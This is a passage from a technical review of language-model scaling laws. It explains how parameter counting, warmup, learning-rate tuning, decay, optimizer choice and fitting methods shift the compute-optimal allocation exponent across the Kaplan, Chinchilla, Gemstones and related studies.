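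The losses behind these opposite trends are close together. With a compute exponent of 0.050, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by 1.7 percent and a speedup of 1.1 lowers it by 0.5 percent, a difference of about 0.03 nats. The largest model was about three times as wide as the smallest, so the 1/width rule made Muon's learning rate about three times too low. On Fong's AdamW curve, an error of that size raises the loss by roughly 0.02 nats. Muon's own curve may be steeper or flatter, but an error in one scaling rule is large enough to produce most of the apparent change in exponent. Qiu's result is better supported on this point, because changing the larger models' learning rate and weight decay by a factor of 2 in either direction never improved them.

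Batch size is another reason optimizer rankings disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the original version of Muon got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon stayed competitive. Optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient could beat AdamW with large batches, but lost that advantage in larger models. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently, and attribute much of the difference to that study's small batches, where methods that average out noise do best, and to its learning rates. The study used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 for its larger models, partly carried over from small ones, whereas Wen and colleagues found in their own sweeps that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters.

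In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each optimizer, which removes one source of unfairness from the comparison. On models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, their new optimizer, ADANA, needed up to 40 percent less compute than AdamW. Its advantage grew with model size, while Muon's shrank. But all the main runs used a batch of only 65,536 tokens, so Muon's advantage may not shrink in the same way at the batch sizes common in large training runs.

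In their final comparison, Fong and colleagues did not tune each optimizer separately, but reused AdamW's learning rate for Muon and Dobb after scaling the updates to a similar size. The loss of the Dobb version that treats each matrix as a single block was higher than Muon's by 0.013, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001 nats as the models grew from 124 million to 1.56 billion parameters. This 0.012-nat narrowing would make Dobb seem to have the better exponent on a plot. A learning rate that is wrong by a factor of 2 raises the loss by almost as much, so a shared rate that suits one of the two optimizers slightly better at some sizes could produce the trend.

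The choice of optimizer can also change the recommended allocation. Qiu and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per parameter was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. At the same compute budget, Muon's best model is therefore about 14 percent larger. If that difference is 14 percent at every budget, the allocation exponent *a* is the same for both optimizers.

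## Repeated fits that explain the Kaplan-Chinchilla disagreement

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. The two laws give similar model sizes for small budgets and increasingly different ones as budgets grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the 2020 law as N = 3.6×10^(−6) × C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters. At about 10^19 operations, this agrees with the optimum from the precise Chinchilla constants, about 280 million parameters. At 5.88×10^23 operations, roughly the compute used for Chinchilla, the 2020 law gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, the best allocation can match the loss of the 2020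 allocation with about a tenth of the compute at this scale, and with about 60 percent at 10^21 operations.

Direct comparisons favor the 2022 law. At 10^21 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size they derived from Kaplan's analysis, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own estimate. Both had the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. These results show which allocation is better, but not why the 2020 exponent was higher.

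### The exponent before the batch-size correction

The exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected fit was 0.88. They had trained every model with batches of 2^19, or 524,288, tokens, which is wasteful for small models. To correct for this, they used the critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns. In their fit it depends only on the loss L:

B_crit = 2×10^8 / L^4.76

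A run that used compute C at batch size B could have reached the same loss with much smaller batches and less compute:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

At a loss of 4 nats, the critical batch is about 270,000 tokens, and the correction divides the compute by 2.9. At 3 nats, the critical batch is about 1.1 million tokens and the divisor is 1.5. The correction therefore shrinks small budgets more than large ones, so the same growth in model size spreads over a wider range of compute and the exponent falls to 0.73. A badly chosen batch size had changed the allocation exponent by 0.15 within the 2020 paper alone.

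### The schedule hypothesis

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the losses of shorter training runs from points partway through one long cosine decay, which made those losses too high. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

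The argument holds only if the missing decay raises the loss more in short runs than in long ones, because an equal increase would raise only the irreducible loss. The cosine-length test in the Chinchilla paper showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not refit the allocation law with mismatched schedules.

They also gave model size as a reason for the disagreement. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The straight lines they fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of their compute-optimal points had different slopes, so a fit to small models alone would have given different predictions for large ones.

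The training text is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute analysis on two other datasets and obtained exponents of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on GitHub code.

### Correcting the 2020 setup one step at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the schedule hypothesis directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result, then removed suspected errors one by one, refitting the exponent each time. The study covers over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and aspect ratios between 32 and 64. The compute budgets range from 1.25×10^16 to 2.56×10^19 operations, each twice the previous one. The researchers used OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb, a much larger collection of web text.

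Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row drops the decay and returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| With the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| With a shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
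| With matched cosine decay | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| With tuned learning rate, batch size and β2, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The 95 percent intervals on RefinedWeb extend at most about 0.02 either side of each estimate. The reproduction uses the same large batch at every model size, so it should be compared with Kaplan's uncorrected 0.88.

A language model's last layer, or head, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the head and the embedding table out of the parameter count N, and therefore out of the compute estimate 6ND. Looking up a vector in the embedding table takes almost no compute, but the head multiplies by all its weights for every token. In the smallest model, with 3 layers and a width of 96, the head has 4.84 million of the 5.17 million parameters, so omitting it understates the compute by a factor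 of nearly 16. In the largest model, the understatement is only 8 percent.

The omission steepens the fitted law because N appears on both axes. The allocation exponent is the growth of log N divided by the growth of log C, and C is calculated from N. Undercounting the small models' parameters adds the same amount to both the numerator and the denominator, which moves an exponent below 1 closer to 1.

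In the 2020 setup, every model warms up for 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. Even the smallest model in the replication needs about 4.9×10^16 operations to process that many tokens, which is more than the two lowest compute budgets allow. At slightly larger budgets, a tiny model can finish the warmup but a more sensibly sized one cannot, so the tiny model has the lower loss. The best number of tokens therefore starts too high and rises slowly as the budget grows. This pushes the exponent for model size toward 1, the value it would have if the number of tokens stayed fixed and all extra compute went into model size.

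The problem shrinks with scale. At the largest budget, a model with about 530 million parameters would train on about 8 billion tokens, and the warmup would take up only a fifth of the run. The same problem appears in Kaplan and colleagues' plots, where the best number of steps was close to or below 3,000 for many of their budgets.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one whose length in tokens equals the number of parameters. Warmup length had little effect on the loss over a wide range when they tested a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups from a quarter to four times the recommended length gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546 nats. A warmup 16 times the recommended length, which took up about 80 percent of the run, gave 3.586. The 2020 warmup distorted the exponent because it took up most or all of the small runs but only a small part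 of the large ones.

To match the learning-rate decay to each run, the researchers trained a separate set of models for every compute budget, using a cosine schedule that ended at 1 percent of the peak rate. This roughly doubled the compute, from 1.54×10^20 to 2.99×10^20 operations. The exponent fell by 0.03 on both datasets and the points lay closer to a straight line, but most of the gap from 0.60 to 0.50 remained.

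Whether this refutes Hoffmann and colleagues' hypothesis depends on what they meant by "schedule". Porian and colleagues take the hypothesis to concern decay, because the Chinchilla paper's test varied decay and kept warmup fixed. If "schedule" includes warmup, the hypothesis was partly right, since correcting the warmup lowered the exponent by 0.10.

All the earlier experiments had used a learning rate of 0.003 and batches of 524,288 tokens. At that batch size, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps, so the researchers swept learning rate and batch size on the smaller models. They also varied β2, which controls how long AdamW averages squared gradients. Small batches give noisier gradients and need longer averaging, so the usual value of 0.95 worked poorly for small models and 0.99 worked better. In the resulting recipe, the 5-million-parameter model has a learning rate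 of 0.013 and batches of about 41,000 tokens, while the 901-million-parameter model has a learning rate of 0.0024 and batches of about 1.3 million tokens.

With these settings, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.497, and extrapolating the law to Chinchilla's compute gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The settings were chosen using only RefinedWeb, but they lowered the exponent on OpenWebText2 to 0.518. DeepSeek had reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 in 2024 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

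The tuning could have biased the result, because every run in the sweep used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with Chinchilla. Models trained at that ratio might have had better settings than the others. To check, the researchers estimated the loss that ideal tuning would achieve at other ratios, using losses from earlier in the sweep's runs. For models above 15 million parameters and ratios above 10, the chosen settings came within 0.01 nats of the estimated best. Correcting for the difference moved the exponent by less than 0.032. With the two smallest budgets left out, it went from 0.489 to 0.500.

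### Which corrections account for the published gap

The size of each step depends partly on the order of the corrections. The last experiment adds tuning and also removes the decay, so the drop from 0.571 to 0.497 reflects both changes. Between the two fits without decay, tuning accounts for a drop of 0.105, from 0.602 to 0.497.

In another experiment, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the other errors, using the long warmup and leaving the head out of the count. The exponent was 0.717, which is 0.118 lower than the 0.835 in the untuned reproduction. Tuning therefore has about the same effect whether it is done before or after the other corrections.

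The value of 0.717 is also very close to Kaplan's published 0.73, which suggests that the 2020 batch-size correction had much the same effect as tuning each model. The remaining error in the published exponent came mainly from the parameter count and the warmup, which together raise the exponent from 0.497 to 0.717. Henighan and colleagues' estimates of 0.64 to 0.75 for images, video and other data have a similar explanation. Their study tuned the smaller models but counted parameters as Kaplan did and used the same long warmup. Shared errors, as well as any common law, may therefore help explain why those exponents are similar across kinds of data.

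### Decay lowers the loss without moving the allocation much

In the same experiments, the changes rank differently by their effect on loss than by their effect on allocation. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets, but made little difference at large ones. Cosine decay lowered the loss substantially, with a benefit that grew with compute, and also seemed to make the loss fall faster as compute increased. A researcher who omits the decay can therefore get nearly the right model size for a given budget but still predict the wrong loss.

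The Chinchilla algebra allows this combination. The allocation exponent is beta/(alpha+beta), while the loss above E at the best allocation falls as C^(−gamma), with

gamma = alpha × beta / (alpha + beta)

If leaving out the decay lowers alpha and beta by 10 percent each, the allocation exponent does not change, but gamma falls by 10 percent, from 0.155 to 0.139. Earlier studies give some reason to expect roughly this pattern. Tissue and colleagues found that annealing helps larger models more, which implies a lower alpha without it, and Bergsma and colleagues found that a fuller decay helps longer runs more, which implies a lower beta without it. Porian and colleagues did not estimate alpha and beta separately, so this explanation is untested.

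Only in the tuned experiment did a power law with an irreducible term fit the best losses well and extrapolate well. To test the extrapolation, the researchers trained the 901-million-parameter model with about 8×10^19 operations, three times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted curve, and none of the 12 other combinations of learning rate and batch size they tried for this model gave a lower loss.

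In the 2020 setup, two errors in the curve of loss against compute happened to cancel. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, and leaving the head out of the count understated their compute. The reproduction's curve therefore nearly overlaps the fully corrected one, even though its allocation exponent is 0.835 rather than 0.497, so a plausible loss curve doesn't guarantee that the allocation is right.

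### How the parameter count bends the law

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) derives the effect of parameter counting algebraically, by working out what Hoffmann and colleagues would have found with Kaplan's definition of N and Kaplan's small models.

If every model has the same aspect ratio R, depth equals width/R, and the usual count of 12 × depth × width² becomes

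N = (12/R) × width³

and the width grows as N^(1/3). The embedding tables hold one vector for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and, in some models, one for each of h positions in the text. They therefore have (v + h) × width parameters, and the total is

N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3), with ω = (v + h) × (R/12)^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted this form to the Chinchilla models, letting the exponent vary, and got an exponent of 0.34, close to 1/3, with ω = 47,491. With Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000, that ω corresponds to an aspect ratio of about 39.

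They then put N_total into the Chinchilla formula and measured compute as 6ND, with N excluding the embeddings:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^alpha + B/(C/(6N))^beta

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best N for each C, and the relation is no longer a power law. Its local exponent g, the slope at one point on log-log axes, satisfies

1/g = 1 − (1/beta) × (N^(2/3) + ω/9)/(N^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((alpha + 1)/beta) × (N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω)

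In a very large model, the embeddings are negligible and g is the usual beta/(alpha+beta). In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3). The parameter term then falls as N^(−alpha/3), and g becomes beta/(alpha/3 + beta). Between these extremes, the same percentage increase in N raises the total by a larger percentage as N grows, which makes the best N rise faster still.

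The table evaluates the formula with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings' share of the total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0% | 0.51 |

A straight line fitted to such a curve gives an average slope that depends on the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, nearly the same range as Kaplan's, and fitted the compute-optimal points. With embeddings excluded from N, the exponent was 0.78 using the refitted constants and 0.74 using the original ones. Including the embeddings lowers these exponents to 0.51 and 0.46, respectively.

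The way parameters are counted also helps explain why the two papers reported such different exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan's uncorrected value was 0.057, and the Chinchilla constants imply 0.155 to 0.178. Excluding embeddings, using small models and fitting a power law without an irreducible term lowered the Chinchilla value to between 0.066 and 0.069 in the simulation. Excluding embeddings from N put models of different depths on a single curve, which made shape look unimportant, but it also distorted the allocation law.

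Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting than Porian and colleagues do. Pearce and Song set out to explain the published exponent of 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from an uncorrected 0.88 and so had a larger gap to explain. Pearce and Song's formula also predicts a larger counting effect than the 0.13 in the table of corrections. It gives an average exponent of at least 0.7 between 2.5 million and 470 million non-embedding parameters, roughly the range of best sizes in Porian's tuned runs. The warmup would then account for little of the gap in a tuned setup. Porian and colleagues restored the counting and warmup errors together in that setup, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

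### Four training schemes on very small models

Pearce and Song checked the algebra by training five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters on a collection of books, for 262 million or 524 million tokens. The exponent was 0.49 when they used total parameters and 0.74 when they used non-embedding parameters.

They then kept the total count and varied the training scheme.

| Learning rate | Decay | Allocation exponent |
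|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best of four for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best of four for each model | One cosine run per model | 0.46 |
| Best of four for each model | Six cosine runs per model, each with its own length | 0.49 |

Choosing the learning rate separately for each model lowered the exponent by 0.09, close to the 0.105 that tuning contributed in the larger study. The schedule made less difference. Hoffmann and colleagues' argument implies that replacing one long cosine schedule with several matched ones should lower the exponent, but here it rose from 0.46 to 0.49. A constant learning rate gave the same result as six matched cosine runs.

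The agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than the individual values in this table. Five model sizes spanning a factor of six cannot determine an exponent to within 0.03, so the apparent rise may be noise. The models are also unusual in that they were trained on passages of only 16 tokens and have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so embeddings must make up almost all of the 0.8-million-parameter model.

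### Effects that shrink or grow with scale

Porian and colleagues' largest compute budget was less than a hundredth of Hoffmann and colleagues', and Pearce and Song's runs were about a thousand times smaller still. Porian and colleagues expect the three distortions they found to fade in larger models, because the head becomes a negligible share of the parameters, a fixed warmup becomes a small share of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to learning rate and batch size. A group that fits its law to models of several billion parameters could therefore copy most of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 choices and still find an exponent near 0.5, which a group working with models of 10 million parameters could not do.

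Learning-rate decay may behave differently, because its effect on the loss grew with compute over the range tested. Neither study shows whether its effect on allocation also grows. The measured shift of 0.03 in the exponent changes the recommended model size by about 37 percent when extrapolated from the study's largest budget to Chinchilla's. Over the same range, the gap between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 changes it tenfold.

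### Later tests

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) reproduced most of the gap in a very different kind of network by changing only which parameters were counted. Saunders, Ren and He trained models whose neurons send all-or-nothing spikes to save energy. They set the learning rate by a rule fitted to the width and used a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. The same 19 runs gave an exponent of 0.748 when the count excluded both vocabulary matrices, 0.624 when it included the output matrix but not the input matrix, and 0.556 when it included both. All three fits used the same losses, so neither the schedule nor the tuning can explain the differences.

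For the middle value, Saunders and colleagues counted the output matrix but not the input matrix. Porian and colleagues counted parameters the same way but found 0.497, so matching the parameter count doesn't make the two studies agree. The spiking exponents are uncertain because they rest on four compute budgets between 3×10^17 and 10^19 operations. When Saunders and colleagues left out one budget at a time, the exponent for total parameters ranged from 0.532 to 0.615.

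*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) recovered both published results with two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time. When embedding parameters were counted, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, and the ratio of their exponents was 0.94. When embedding parameters were excluded, the exponents were 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for data, with the same learning-rate schedule. If compute is 6ND with the same N throughout, these two exponents should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.13, so the individual values are only approximate. The researchers suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models.

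Barkeshli and colleagues also found a possible effect of parameterization. Under μP, the loss fell faster with model size, with an average exponent of about 0.5, compared with 0.35 under the standard parameterization. The allocation exponent under μP was about 0.42, which is consistent with the steeper parameter term. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the μP runs also used shorter passages (50 tokens instead of 100) and smaller batches (100 sequences instead of 512).

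*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) provides further evidence that tuning matters. It measured how many hyperparameter configurations a researcher must try at each model size before a scaling law appears. No law was visible with 4 configurations per size, and the estimate was still unreliable with 16. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Few small-scale studies search that widely, so an unusual exponent from one of them may reflect its tuning more than its architecture or data.

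## Large model suites and re-analyses of published runs

Two scaling-law fits can disagree even when the models were trained in the same way, because the researchers may have sampled different combinations of model size and data or used different fitting methods. Large suites with public checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) help separate these causes. Researchers can refit the law to different subsets of the same runs and see how much the allocation exponent *a* changes.

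### The Gemstones suite

*Gemstones* provides the most direct evidence against the claim that hyperparameters hardly affect scaling fits. Its suite has 22 language models in five size groups, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. Each of the larger groups contains one model of conventional proportions, one wide model and one deep model. The researchers trained every model on 350 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant after a short warmup. They saved the weights every 2 billion tokens, which gave them over 4,000 checkpoints.

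The researchers varied the training recipe in two ways. First, they repeated the first 100 billion tokens of training at half the learning rate. Second, they took the constant-rate checkpoints from every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion and cooled each one down, lowering the rate to zero while training on 10 percent more tokens. The cooled-down models have seen between 11 and 110 billion tokens.

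Models of such different shapes need different learning rates. The researchers divided a base rate by width × √depth, and chose the base from runs of 1,000 steps on four extreme shapes. With this rule, some of the widest models became unstable after about 50 billion tokens. The researchers reran them with more cautious settings, so those models' late checkpoints come from a slightly different recipe.

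### Fitting the lower edge of the loss curves

Hoffmann and colleagues' envelope method picks the best model in each of many narrow compute bins. This works when the models differ only in size, because each size is then the best choice for some range of budgets. In a suite with many shapes, some models are never the best choice at any budget, and there are too few good ones to fill every bin. The method still takes the best checkpoint from each bin, so some mediocre checkpoints enter the fit.

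*Gemstones* replaces the bins with a convex hull. The fit uses only the few checkpoints on the lower hull of a plot of loss against compute. A checkpoint is excluded if it lies above the straight line between two others. The rest of the method is unchanged.

Because the hull fit uses few points, its stability depends on which data are removed. When the researchers left out one model at a time, its recommendations varied less than those of the parametric fit, which uses every checkpoint. But sampling checkpoints every 10 billion tokens instead of every 2 billion changed the hull's law and hardly changed the parametric one.

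### How far the exponent moved

The table gives the allocation exponent for each set of checkpoints. The middle columns are based on all parameters, and the last column gives the hull fit with embedding parameters excluded.

| Checkpoints in the fit | Hull | Parametric | Hull, no embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constant-rate checkpoints | 0.458 | 0.697 | 0.569 |
| Only those up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.627 |
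| Only those after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.967 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| Cooled down | 0.597 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

The paper measures each change against the first row, but the second row is a fairer baseline because both training variants stop near 100 billion tokens. Compared with the second row, halving the learning rate raises the hull exponent by 0.014 and lowers the parametric exponent by 0.025. Cooldown raises the hull exponent by 0.098 and the parametric exponent by less than 0.001.

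A real effect of cooldown on the best allocation should appear in both the hull and the parametric fit, so the hull result probably has another cause as well. The researchers fitted the hull to constant-rate checkpoints spaced 2 billion tokens apart, but to cooled-down models spaced 11 billion apart. When they used the coarser spacing for both sets in the parametric fit, the difference vanished. The cooled-down set also has no model trained on fewer than 11 billion tokens, which is more than the best amount of data under the constant-rate hull law for budgets below about 1.5×10^19 operations.

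The recommended sizes are consistent with this explanation. At 10^21 operations, the recommended size is about 1.75 billion parameters under the constant-rate law and about 1.86 billion under the cooled-down law. At 10^19, where the cooled-down set lacks short runs, the sizes are 176 million and 119 million, respectively.

The jump to 0.799 is an extreme case of the same problem. According to the law for the first 100 billion tokens, 120 billion tokens is the compute-optimal training length for a model with about 2.5 billion parameters, but the largest model in the suite has only 2 billion. Every checkpoint after 120 billion tokens therefore comes from a model trained past its compute-optimal point. Among these checkpoints, the best available model at each compute budget is the largest one that can still be trained on 120 billion tokens. Its size grows in direct proportion to compute, which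 pushes the exponent toward 1, and the exponent reaches 0.967 when embeddings are excluded.

The fitting method affects the exponent more than either change to the training recipe does. On the same constant-rate checkpoints, the hull fit gives an exponent of 0.458 and the parametric fit gives 0.697, a gap slightly larger than the one between Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50. With each tenfold increase in compute, the recommended number of tokens per parameter rises by about 20 percent under the hull law but falls by a factor of 2.5 under the parametric law.

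In another test, *Gemstones* changed only the selection of models, using five from its suite that resembled five Chinchilla models in size and aspect ratio, and keeping checkpoints with similar token counts. Parametric fits to these subsets lowered the exponent from 0.697 to 0.632 for the *Gemstones* suite but raised it from 0.513 to 0.612 for the Chinchilla runs, even though five models are enough for a reliable fit by a published rule of thumb.

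None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shape on the exponent, which would require separate fits to a family of deep models and a family of wide ones. One fit uses only the models with a width of 512, which have 11 to 16 layers and about 100 million parameters each. Their sizes are too similar to show clearly how loss falls with size.

### Depth, compute and training time

At equal compute, the deeper models in the suite generally reached a lower loss. Among the models with about 1 billion parameters, benchmark accuracy rose as depth increased from 8 to 18 to 36 layers. The models ranked in the same order by loss on three other collections of web text.

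When the researchers compared models by GPU-hours, wider models performed better than deeper ones. A processor can work on many columns of a wide layer at once, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. The size of this advantage depends on the software. The researchers split each layer across processors and did not use pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers to different processors and might have helped the deep models.

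Adding depth stopped helping in the narrowest models. The least efficient shapes, which were very narrow and deep, needed about 50 percent more compute and more than 200 percent more GPU-hours than the best shape to reach the same loss. Under Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, 50 percent more compute lowers the loss by about 2 percent, so the difference in loss for even these extreme shapes is within the few percent that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. Dey and colleagues would expect a better correction for depth to narrow the gap.

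Comparisons between such shapes also depend on how a researcher counts compute. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out some of the operations in attention, and for some shapes the detailed count in *Gemstones* is up to about 1.5 times as high. The choice matters much less for models of ordinary proportions. *(Mis)Fitting* found no visible difference between fits using the usual estimate and fits using a detailed count.

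### Fixed and swept learning rates

*(Mis)Fitting* surveys 51 scaling papers and adds new experiments. Of the 51 papers, 45 fit a quantitative law and 40 describe the training process, but only 19 provide the analysis code and 17 the measured scores or the checkpoints. So a reader who suspects that a learning rate or a sampling choice distorted a trend can rarely refit it.

The researchers trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters at learning rates a factor of 2 apart, which let them simulate a study that doesn't tune the learning rate. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the best run at each combination of model size and data. They then fitted it to the runs at a single learning rate, trying 0.001 (the best for the largest model), 0.002, and 0.004 (the best for the smallest). Finally, they fitted it to all the runs together.

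The fitted laws "vary dramatically", in the paper's words, but pooling every learning rate gave nearly the same law as choosing the best one each time. A fixed rate of 0.001 gave the closest fit to its own data, and a fixed rate of 0.004 gave the law most like Chinchilla's. Yet each of these rates is four times too low or too high for models at one end of the range, so a close fit or an exponent near Chinchilla's is poor evidence that the learning rate was well tuned.

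The pooled result makes more sense if every model size has a similar share of badly tuned runs, because changes in the constants E, A and B can then account for most of the extra loss. The fitting procedure also gives less weight to points far from the curve. A fixed learning rate instead raises the loss at one end of the range of model sizes, which changes the slope of the curve.

The tilt should be small, however. On the curve Fong and colleagues measured, a learning rate four times too low raises the loss by about 0.04 nats. If that increase enters the parameter term for the 12-million-parameter model and shrinks to zero at 1 billion parameters, alpha rises by about 0.005 and *a* falls by about 0.004. Mistuning may have raised the loss more in these experiments, where some runs lasted only 100 steps and spent half of them in warmup. But the fit itself was also unstable.

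The researchers also refit the law to the same runs, changing only the optimizer's starting values for the five constants. A search from thousands of starting points often gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, while a search from the single most promising point gave the closest. The runs provide little evidence for choosing between these fits at the largest model sizes, because the 300-million- and 1-billion-parameter models each have only one training length. The simulation shows that changing the learning rate can change the fitted law, but the fit is too unstable to show how much of that change came from the models' losses.

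The range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the sample had a clearer effect. When the researchers kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.

### The precision of the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for their parametric estimate of *a*, which Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out is implausibly narrow. The standard error of 0.018 that Besiroglu and colleagues found implies an 80 percent interval about 0.046 wide, 46 times the published width. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, the published interval would require about 2,000 times as many runs. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it would take over 600,000 experiments, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran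 fewer than 500.

If two independent studies each estimate the exponent with a standard error of 0.018, their estimates would have to differ by about 0.05 before the gap exceeded two standard errors of the difference. The threshold can be lower within one study, because two fits to mostly the same runs share much of their error.

The model sizes used in the Chinchilla fit are also uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published sizes differ by 3.6 to 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives for the listed depths and widths. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduces 44 of the 50 published sizes. They refitted the law with the published sizes, the standard formula's sizes and the five-matrix sizes. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

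They also stretched the range of sizes deliberately, replacing each N with

N′ = m × (N/m)^s

where m is the geometric mean of the model sizes. An s above 1 makes small models look smaller and large ones look larger. The fitted alpha was then almost exactly the original value divided by s. This is a useful model of a hyperparameter rule that favors one end of the range. With s = 1.05, a hundredfold range of sizes looks 26 percent wider. Using the constants from Besiroglu's refit, alpha falls by 5 percent and *a* rises from 0.513 to 0.525, which is less than one standard error.

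Random errors in the individual model sizes mostly widened the confidence intervals and slightly lowered alpha. Tuning errors that vary from model to model, with no trend across sizes, should have a similar effect.

### Which combinations of size and data a study samples

Many studies train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed why such runs can't support a reliable allocation law. If D = kN in every run, the Chinchilla formula becomes

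L = E + A × N^(−alpha) + B × k^(−beta) × N^(−beta)

Both terms now fall as powers of N. If alpha and beta are equal, the terms merge into one, and the data determine only the sum A + B × k^(−alpha). Many pairs of A and B then fit the runs equally well but give different predictions at any other ratio. If the exponents are close but not equal, A and B can in principle be estimated separately, but only imprecisely. The condition number for A and B, which compares how precisely the data determine the best- and worst-determined combinations of the two, grows as 1/(alpha − beta)².

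A wide spread of ratios solves the problem. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a planned spread is wide enough and applied it to 24 published designs. Eleven passed, and most of the 13 that failed came close. The Chinchilla runs pass easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

They then trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters under a single recipe and compared two ways of choosing the runs. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that crossed 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data. Fits to the grid predicted unseen runs better in 97.3 percent of comparisons and cut the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156. On text from Wikipedia, one pair of fits gave *a* = 0.36 for the fixed ratios and *a* = 0.68 for the grid.

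The 0.32 gap arose without any change in architecture, optimizer or schedule. The 0.68 figure may still be wrong, because the grid's fit put the irreducible loss at zero, which is implausible for natural text. The grid's advantage may also depend on the setting. In other groups' published runs, grid-like subsets beat fixed-ratio subsets of the same size only about half the time at the test's usual threshold.

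The checkpoints in the *Gemstones* parametric fit range from about 5 to 7,000 tokens per parameter, so poor coverage can't explain the fit's high exponent. The formula's shape may not hold across so wide a range.

### When the formula is wrong at the edges

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of runs. One was the Farseer grid, with 404 combinations of size and data. The other was their own, with 134. In the Farseer runs, extra data helped large models more than small ones. They therefore proposed

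L = (A/N^alpha + B/D^beta)^k + E

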